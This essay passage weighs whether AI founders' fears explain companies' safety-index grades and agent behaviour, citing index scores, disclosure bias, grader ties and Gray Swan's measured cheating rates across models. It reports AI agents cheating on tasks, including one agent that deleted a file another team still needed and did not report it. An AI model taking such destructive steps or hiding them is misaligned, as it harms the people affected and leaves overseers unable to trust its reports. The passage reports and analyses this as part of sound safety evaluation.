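The top three companies all had founders who warned early that AI could be catastrophic. Musk, who founded xAI, has warned about AI for longer than almost any other founder. With xAI included, the four companies average 1.90, against 0.77 for the other five. This looks like good evidence that fear makes companies more careful, but xAI is a serious exception, because the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

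Another possible explanation for the scores is how much each company discloses. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, with an average of 1.83, while the other four average 0.58. The experts relied mainly on what companies publish or disclose, so a secretive company can fail even if its engineers are careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have more money for testing and more reason to satisfy American and European regulators than most of the others do.

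The graders' beliefs matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panelists share the institute's fears about advanced AI. Founders with the same fears are more likely to publish the kind of plan these experts want to read. Mistral, a French company, objected that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Tallinn's ties to both the institute and Anthropic suggest a possible conflict of interest. However, outsiders assign the grades, and xAI still received a poor one despite Musk's early donation of $10 million to the institute.

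Even the leading companies scored badly on their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the risk that supposedly inspired them. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. The index is moderate evidence that founders' fears affect what companies study and disclose, but it can't show that those companies' models are much safer.

### Which models cheat?

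Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

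Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's models cheated in 4.1 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven best performers. Open models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia were among the worst, and Musk's Grok 4.7 was worse still, cheating in 50.9 percent of runs.

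The results within Google make it difficult to credit founders for this ranking. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The gap between the best and worst of the three is

62.8 − 8.0 = 54.8 percentage points,

which is larger than the gap of 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. All three Gemini models came from the same company, with the same history and the same founders. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so differences in size, age and training probably explain much more of the gap than anything Hassabis believed in 2010.

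A customer who pays for an agent to fix a program wants it fixed, so OpenAI would have a commercial reason to reduce cheating even if none of its founders had worried about extinction. Precautions that customers don't notice or don't want would be better evidence of a company's beliefs. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a better example than its low cheating rate, because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.
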